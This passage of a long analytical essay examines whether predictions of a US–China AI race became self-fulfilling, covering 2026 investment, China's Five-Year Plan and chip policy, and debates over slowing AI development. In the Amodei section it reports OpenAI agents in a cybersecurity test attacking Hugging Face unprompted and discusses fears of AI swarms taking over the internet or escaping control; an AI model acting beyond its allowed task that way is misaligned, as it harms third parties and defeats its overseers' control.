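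### What happened when investors lost confidence

In autumn 2026 investors began to doubt that AI would earn back what companies were spending on it. If the spending depended on investors' belief, it should then have fallen.

On 14 October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it in that time. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13%, the worst day in its history, after its earnings and revenue missed analysts' forecasts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 4.4% on 5 November.

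President Trump blamed the November fall on the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, in which American voters backed limits on data centres. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that this is wrong because AI shares were already falling in October over doubts about revenue. They are probably right about October, but the election may still have made the November fall worse, since companies can't earn money from data centres they aren't allowed to build.

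The four large companies barely changed their plans. The top of their combined guidance for 2026 fell from $745 billion in July to $740 billion in October. Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, but said suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon reported its results a few hours after Alphabet's worst day, so it had just seen how investors could react to spending on this scale. It still kept its $220 billion plan and said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Its shares then fell by about 7%.

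The four companies kept spending on data centres even though their money was running short. Over the year to September, they had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in.

Borrowing filled part of the gap. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Including commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, these companies owed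 more than $4 trillion. The Bank expected the industry to need even more financing in 2027. It also said that AI investment had supported global growth, so a sudden stop in that investment would also do harm.

By October shareholders were punishing the largest companies for their spending, but the companies did not cut it. This is evidence against the simplest account of a self-fulfilling prediction, in which excited investors push companies into a race they would otherwise have avoided. It doesn't show why the companies kept spending. They may have been responding to demand, since Microsoft still had more customers than it could serve, but a company afraid of its rivals would also have refused to cut first.

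Contracts made it hard to cut spending quickly. Alphabet had promised to pay $924 billion for future purchases and another $152 billion for leases and other obligations. Those commitments run past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, and total about five times Alphabet's capital expenditure for 2026. If a race prediction persuaded Alphabet to sign contracts in 2025, the company could still be building under them years after everyone had stopped believing the prediction.

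Projects with weaker backing were more at risk. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned data centre investment in the third quarter, before the November fall, and that cancellations doubled. Local opposition was growing, and some defenders of the industry responded by citing the AI race. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres.

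Smaller companies that rent out computing power for AI, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, rely much more on outside money. In December analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence cut their forecast of these companies' capital expenditure for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). They blamed scarcer financing, limits on infrastructure and growing concern about data centre expansion. They cut their forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. These are analysts' estimates rather than the companies' own plans, but the pattern is consistent with investors' beliefs mattering most to companies that can't fund themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic started out needing outside money too, so a race prediction could do much more to help create a new competitor than to change an established company's budget.

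The four large companies gave their October guidance before the worst of the share falls, and they usually announce their plans for the new year in late January and early February. In October, Fitzgerald thought they would probably spend a trillion dollars together in 2027. If they plan to spend much less than that while customers are still waiting for capacity, investors' confidence will have mattered more to them than it seemed to in the autumn.

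## Whether China took up the race

American companies can race each other without China, but the prediction that the two countries will race to AGI comes true only if China also tries to get there first. American intelligence agencies looked for a Chinese AGI project in 2017 and found none. For years afterwards, American executives and politicians talked about a race, and from October 2022 the US government limited the chips China could buy. If either made China race, its plans and spending should have shifted towards AGI.

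### AI for the whole economy

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, an initiative to use AI in every industry. The government announced it in 2024 and wants to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Transformer reports that the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The policy's most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with an ageing population. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals within five years.

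China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison suggests that AI could affect national power, since the steam engine helped make Britain a great power. But countries gained from steam and electricity by using them widely, so inventing them a few months earlier would have mattered little.

In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities up to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in Caixin Global, described the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models. Both descriptions are fair, because the plan says a great deal about AI but mostly discusses uses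 such as running power grids, breeding crops, tutoring pupils and helping local clinics with diagnosis.

### Half a sentence on general AI

China's *15th Five-Year Plan* mentions AGI once, at the end of a sentence about AI agents, robots and other research fields. The government will encourage work on these "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", according to the English translation published by the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKO).

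*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis in the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, identifies the plan's mention of AGI as the first in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023. The phrase "exploring pathways" doesn't suggest a deadline or confidence in any one method. The premier's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, left AGI out, and Johanna Costigan infers in DigiChina that officials see it as a longer-term goal.

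The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and suggests that the planners probably don't understand what AGI would mean. They may instead understand it but not expect it by 2030.

The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous. Transformer translates it more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which describes a tool with many uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually compare the machine with a person. Concordia AI thinks either translation is possible. Xinhua, China's state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in its English report, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The plan could therefore be read as promising either more versatile software or a machine that matches people. The translation can't settle which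 the planners meant, so their spending is better evidence.

### Computing power and money

A state that wanted to build AGI by the American method of training ever larger models would need to devote an enormous number of chips to one project. Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power. The Five-Year Plan makes this a little less clear-cut, because in it the government promises nationwide "monitoring and scheduling" of computing power and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters.

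Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in DigiChina's collection that the national network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments had built many of these centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. State-owned firms and government agencies also tend to run their own small centres and compete for the same scarce chips. A network that shares out idle chips among thousands of users is close to the opposite of a crash programme. It is also poorly suited to training one huge model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and distance slows that exchange.

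The very large clusters would be much more useful for AGI. So far the plan promises only to study whether to build them.

Chinese developers also have far less money. According to Transformer, Zhipu AI, one of the country's best-known AI companies, raised about $2 billion from investors and its sale of shares, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Alibaba's plan to spend $52 billion over three years averages about $17 billion a year, roughly an eighth of Amazon's capital expenditure in 2025. Lower building costs in China narrow the gap, but by much less than a factor of eight.

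Low spending doesn't prove a lack of interest, however. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If these shortages are part of why China is holding back, export controls may be suppressing a race, and China could join one once it has enough chips of its own.

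### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, is the best-known case against the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also warns that the story could become self-fulfilling.

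In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. But he sees little sign that Chinese leaders are trying to gain lasting dominance through AI.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see current methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. The two writers also see no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

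Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. The Five-Year Plan's heavy emphasis on robots fits that advice, though China's many factories and shrinking workforce would be reason enough to invest in them.

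### Evidence that China is racing

Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, whose chief executives have all said so. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg headline reporting that AGI had become Alibaba's "primary objective", and count Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, acknowledge an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

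This weakens Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" more than it weakens his view of the Chinese state, because an executive's ambition isn't government policy. But a race can begin without a government, as it did in the United States, where OpenAI started with a handful of people and less money than Zhipu has raised.

The government is also competing in AI. Chorzempa finds military metaphors in the Five-Year Plan, such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and talk of "fierce international competition". The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that Chinese officials have proposed using the country's "national system" to mobilise resources for AI. According to Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, which suggests that the comparison with electricity understates the urgency Beijing attaches to it.

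Most of this competition is not about AGI. An article in the industry newspaper China Electronics News (2026) describes a shift in global AI competition from technical performance to entire industrial ecosystems, and urges China to take a leading position in applications. David Sacks defined winning similarly when he said he wanted the world to run on American technology. The two governments may well be competing for customers and suppliers, even though many Americans discuss a race to superintelligence.

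A secret programme is harder to rule out. Anyone who had judged American intentions in 1943 from published documents would have missed the Manhattan Project. But an AGI effort using current methods would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and a large share of the country's best chips, all of which outsiders can try to track. A small research project would be much easier to hide. The public evidence therefore counts strongly against an enormous Chinese AGI programme, but only weakly against a modest one that could grow later.

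### How China responded to export controls

American policy has changed Chinese behaviour most clearly in the chip industry, but Chinese leaders wanted their own chips long before people in Washington were talking about AGI. China set up a national chip fund in 2014 and topped it up in 2019, so neither race predictions nor the 2022 export controls can explain why the fund exists. The $47.5 billion announced in May 2024 was its third instalment.

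The export controls might explain the size of the third instalment of China's chip fund, which was about as large as the first two combined. The Five-Year Plans show a similar change. Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina that the 2021 plan, drafted before the sweeping controls, treated chips as part of ordinary modernisation. The 2026 plan calls for "decisive breakthroughs" and emphasises self-reliance much more. ChatGPT also appeared between the two plans, so the timing alone can't show which changes the controls caused.

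The details suggest that China was responding to American export controls rather than to talk of AGI. Schaefer attributes the drive to make better use of existing data centres to the shortage of advanced chips. Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that American rules also forced Chinese designers to move production to China from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips.

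Chinese governments have made domestic chips cheaper to use. Charles Sun, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, writes that the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids, and that some data centres using Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because companies whose models don't run on such chips struggle to win government contracts.

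China then began to reject American chips. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the Trump administration decided in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China again. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in its chips, which the company denied. According to an August 2025 commentary from UTS (2025), the officials were likely to ban the chips from government and defence purchases, and the suspicion also gave Beijing leverage in trade talks. The following month the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By April 2026 the *China Bulletin* (2026) from USCC, the commission that had asked Congress for an AGI Manhattan Project, was describing pressure from Chinese leaders to use domestic hardware.

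The Chinese government's refusal of foreign chips is probably the best evidence that it was not sprinting towards AGI. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would want every chip it could get. Refusing them makes sense for a government with a longer horizon, which will accept slower progress now to avoid depending on a rival later. Chinese companies had different priorities. IT Brief New Zealand quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as complaining that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

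The controls thus intensified a contest over chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of American restrictions and Chinese responses a "snowball effect". This exchange resembles the security dilemma. China tried to protect itself as its access to an essential technology shrank, and its progress then gave Americans a reason for further restrictions.

Race predictions may have contributed indirectly. If fear of a Chinese AGI made the American controls broader, it also increased China's need for its own chips, even if nobody in Beijing took the AGI story seriously. With plenty of its own chips, China would be better able to race later, and the United States would have lost a way to slow it down.

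### DeepSeek's R1

In December 2024 DeepSeek, which Liang had founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, released its V3 model. The company reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many people compared this figure with the billions that American companies were spending, but the figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips.

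R1 followed on 20 January 2025, under a licence that let anyone use and modify it. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 to reason at length before answering, largely by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer could check. R1 came close to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had first shown the previous September.

DeepSeek had trained both models on Nvidia's H800, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with the first American controls, and the United States banned its sale to China a year later. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that a good team could do a lot with chips the early rules allowed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the later rules would work.

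A week after the release, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Chuck Schumer made the same comparison. Sputnik and R1 both shook Americans' confidence that their rival was well behind. But Sputnik was the first satellite, and a Soviet state programme launched it on a military rocket, whereas R1 nearly matched a four-month-old American model and was given away by a private company. Publishing a model is an odd way to seek a decisive strategic advantage, because rivals can copy it at once. Sun reads DeepSeek's openness as a sensible commercial bet for a company short of computing power, and one that also happened to suit the government.

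Americans used R1 to support what they already wanted. David Sacks cited it as a reason to deregulate. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several analysts argued that it strengthened the case for export controls rather than for faster American development. Dario Amodei also defended the controls, and wrote that democracies needed better models than China's to prevail. Opponents of the controls could reply that DeepSeek had become efficient because chips were scarce.

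After DeepSeek and Zhipu showed that they could come close to the best Western models, the Chinese government put more effort into getting AI adopted, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. In his 2026 work report, Premier Li Qiang praised Chinese models for leading the world's open-source AI and promised to support the developers who build on them. If Chinese leaders had been waiting for proof that they could win a race to AGI, the release of R1 would have been an excellent time to announce one, but they promoted the use of existing models instead.

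A follower may not need to race to stay close. The USCC reports accusations that several leading Chinese laboratories built strong models partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If the accusations are true, faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress, because Chinese laboratories have better models to copy. American observers could then mistake the shrinking gap for evidence that China is racing.

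### What Chinese audiences heard

The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, as experts were gathering in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. The plan's first line states that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, attended a meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

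This is the most direct evidence that American race talk affected the argument inside China, but it is a single secondhand remark from an unnamed person. The speaker also had a reason to tell an American visitor that American policy was the obstacle. Still, the claim is plausible, because an official who proposes slowing down for safety has to answer colleagues who think a rival will exploit the delay. American advocates of regulation face the same objection about China.

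Chinese policy did not become less cautious after the race message, at least in public, which suggests that the message did not badly damage the case for safety in China. At the same conference, Li Qiang announced an action plan on global AI governance. The Five-Year Plan has more on AI safety than its predecessor, including managing risks throughout a system's life, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. China's industry minister told reporters in March 2026 that AI must "remain under the control of people". However, AI Safety in China cautions that the plan names only a narrow set of risks: data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Addressing these would not require anyone to slow down work on AGI, so the Shanghai speaker could be right about stronger guardrails.

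American actions, as well as speeches, gave people in Beijing reason to conclude that Washington wants to hold China back. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.

### The draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The proposed bans include core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defence or essential government work.

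The draft would also cover companies that deploy models containing restricted technology overseas, though foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology that developers have already made public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

Rendall and colleagues had argued that the AI contest still lacked the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The draft brings the contest somewhat closer to that race. In July the commerce ministry had reportedly discussed restricting exports with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Analysts at Trivium China described Beijing limiting the spread of Chinese models abroad while Washington limited their entry into the United States. If China stopped publishing its best models, one of the strongest signs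 that it isn't racing for dominance would disappear.

The draft export controls look more like a product of economic rivalry, and perhaps retaliation, than preparation for a secret AGI project. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Governments usually say that about export controls, but the list also includes solar and biomedical technology, and China used it in 2020 to restrict recommendation algorithms like TikTok's. China now exports valuable technology, and it has reasons to protect that technology whether or not AGI is near. The exemptions for open-source models also suggest that the government still wants foreigners to build on them.

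### How much of the test China meets

The table applies the four-step test to a race for AGI and to the contest over chips, which people often treat as the same thing.

| Step | Race for AGI between the two states | Contest over chips |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome was open | Probably: China had made no national commitment to AGI | Only its size and speed: China already wanted its own chips |
| The rival believed the prediction | Weak evidence: some Chinese experts heard it, but officials' private views are unknown | Chinese leaders had good reason to expect further restrictions, since some were already in force |
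| The rival acted because of it | No clear change of course towards AGI | Yes, mainly because of the controls rather than the talk |
| Those acts produced the competition | Not so far | They enlarged a contest that was already under way |

As far as public evidence shows, American talk of a race has not made the Chinese state race for AGI. This weakens both the claim that the prophecy has already fulfilled itself and the argument that the United States should race because China is racing. It is harder to tell whether such talk influenced Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba do want AGI, but their leaders could have got that ambition from OpenAI's products and research rather than from talk of a race between nations.

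China could still decide to race. Its leaders have kept AGI as a research topic, and a growing supply of domestic chips will make a larger effort easier. They might also race because AI has become much more capable, which would make it hard to attribute the decision to American predictions. A decision to build the very large clusters and reserve them for one or two developers would be a much clearer sign of racing than another mention of general AI in a plan. To show that American predictions caused a decision to race, historians would need records of what Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to do.

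## Race predictions and the 2026 debate about slowing down

By 2026 the Chinese state still showed no clear sign of racing to AGI, but the usual American objection to slowing down had become the fear that it would. President Trump raised this objection in May against a fairly mild order on AI safety. It came up again in September, when the head of Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down while agreeing with the administration that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous.

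### The order Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in front of technology executives. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

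The order would have required very little. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which companies would share new models with the government before release. Officials worried that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public, might help attackers break into important computer networks.

Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) quotes Trump giving competition with China as his reason for the delay. It is less certain that this was his main reason, because anonymous sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. The China argument was also weak, because any company that thought the reviews would slow it down could have declined to take part.

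By 2 June, Trump had issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The China argument therefore delayed a voluntary policy by less than two weeks. It may also have softened the order's text, but only a comparison of the drafts would show that.

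Later in June the administration did something much more likely to lose the United States its lead when it banned Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. It feared that people could get round the models' cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, the administration relied on export control law because there was no AI safety law to use.

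That same month, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If the government had taken this literally, it would have accepted some risk of cyberattacks to keep its best models in use. The ban suggests that officials cared about the lead, but cared more about a specific danger once they could see it.

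### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because, since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

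Amodei was also thinking of an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

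His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. He described some of this coordination as "legally challenging" without government support.
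3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, though he wasn't asking anyone to stop training models.

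*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei as also saying that the democracies could slow down only by as much time as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected Chinese projects to take the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. If those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

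Amodei was still predicting a race. In May his company, Anthropic, had said in a paper that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. It also described the American lead in computing power as substantial. In the September essay, Amodei keeps the coalition of democracies from his 2024 essay and asks it to use up some of its lead.

### Do the two halves conflict?

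Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, thinks they do. Amodei worries that AI built by American companies will escape human control but, according to Bauschard, assumes that the same kind of system will obey the Chinese state if China builds it. This is a little unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would face the control problem too, and he considers obedient military AI only in the case where they solve it.

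Bauschard is more persuasive when he asks what either country would be leading in. A country with a better benchmark score still needs minerals, factories, energy and engineers to build an army of drones. He adds that a very large American lead might convince Beijing that its time to act was running out, and could tempt it to move against Taiwan or disrupt American projects. Katzke and Futerman had made a similar objection to a government AGI project.

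Amodei wants a year or two for safety research, but many people put the American lead in AI research at only a few months. If the United States can slow down by no more than its lead, most of the extra time has to come from China also slowing down or from tighter export controls that lengthen the lead. The plan therefore depends heavily on the third step, which Amodei treats as the most doubtful.

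His limit closely resembles the leader's rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity towards the runner-up. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, so that losing looks as bad as a disaster, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk triples to 60%. So talk about China can shorten a slowdown by making the lead look smaller or by making second place look worse. Amodei asks for restraint in the same essay in which he warns how bad second place would be. The warning may well be right, but it makes his request harder to grant.

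The limit would matter less if a few months were the wrong measure of the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. It can also run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. On this view, the United States could let China narrow the gap in model quality and still pull away again.

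Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as all of China. So far China has shown no clear sign of pooling its chips. The other danger is that export controls fail. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and selling China advanced chips gives away part of the advantage that would let the United States slow down safely.

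### Objections from Washington and Beijing

Many of Amodei's competitors supported him. Garekar reports that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call, and that Elon Musk and Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Musk had once feared that Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, and Nadella had announced in 2023 that the race was starting that day.

Their support was weak evidence of good faith, since even a company that intended to keep racing would like its rivals to slow down. Hosting outside evaluators is better evidence because it exposes a company to embarrassment.

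Trump rejected the proposal the next day. He said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said there could be guardrails but didn't name any, and argued that winning would itself help with the risks. He also spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*).

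Winning the race would help with some risks, such as China's armed forces using AI against the United States. But it would not protect against losing control of AI, because the first country to build an uncontrollable system would also be the first to face it.

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump. David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. Critics of the industry were suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wrote that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should police itself.

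Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called the risks overblown, had just as obvious an interest in avoiding a slowdown, since a slower industry might buy fewer of his company's chips.

Trump said that a slowdown would help China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. European governments said that halting AI was not an option. The American and Chinese objections both had merit. China would gain if only American companies slowed down, but it would stay behind the United States if everyone slowed down together while Washington kept limiting China's access to chips. Amodei wanted to keep the export controls, so Chinese readers could reasonably see his plan as a way of protecting the American lead.

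Fear of a race with China was therefore helping to block the kind of agreement that could have prevented one. It is less clear that Trump would have accepted a slowdown without that fear. He had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and according to Garekar he saw light regulation as good for the economy, so he may have been using China to justify a policy he already wanted.

### The antitrust suit

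Companies that wanted to slow down together also had a legal problem. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for slowing development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

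American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell, because customers then get less for their money. An agreement to delay better models looks similar, even if the motive is safety. The subscribers still have to show that the companies made an agreement, and executives who praise the same essay may not have made one.

The law lets each company slow down alone. Sacks told the laboratories to do so if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But he overlooked why they wanted to slow down together. A laboratory that waits alone loses customers, staff and investors to those that keep going.

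Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. They could both be right, because a company can publish its safety research or let in evaluators on its own, but a shared limit on speed requires companies to agree. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies know which conversations are legally safe, though it wouldn't stop private customers from suing.

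In an assurance game, a company may reassure its rivals by saying publicly that it would hold back if others did. The subscribers who brought the suit are treating such statements as evidence of a conspiracy. An executive who announces that his company is racing doesn't run that risk, so the suit gives companies another reason to talk about racing rather than restraint, whether or not it succeeds.

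A law that limited every company's speed would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need to agree on anything among themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

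None of these commitments limits how fast a company may train or release models. Basu sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company might delay a release after a bad report from an auditor, but it would not have to.

The signatories disagreed about what came next. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" but does not specify them. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which also reports that Mark Zuckerberg used the occasion to stress that the public needed to trust the technology. In December the White House gave the companies until the end of the year to have internal safety teams and outside auditors, and set a deadline of 31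 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Auditors could still affect the pace of development, because an agreement to slow down requires someone who can tell whether a company has held back a training run. If the accord puts competent evaluators inside all the leading American companies, compliance with a later limit would be much easier to check. But the accord does not help Americans and Chinese see inside each other's laboratories.

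The companies kept competing. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products designed to make its AI more independent. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, and its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety, while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

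### How much time a waiting period would buy

Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law requiring a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The government could lengthen the wait. The aim is to stop AI from building its own successors without people understanding the process.

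Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself and delay one large training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated what such measures would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks Amodei's proposals are helpful but far too weak. The estimates are medians from the group's model and are very uncertain.

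| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60–90 day wait for every model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
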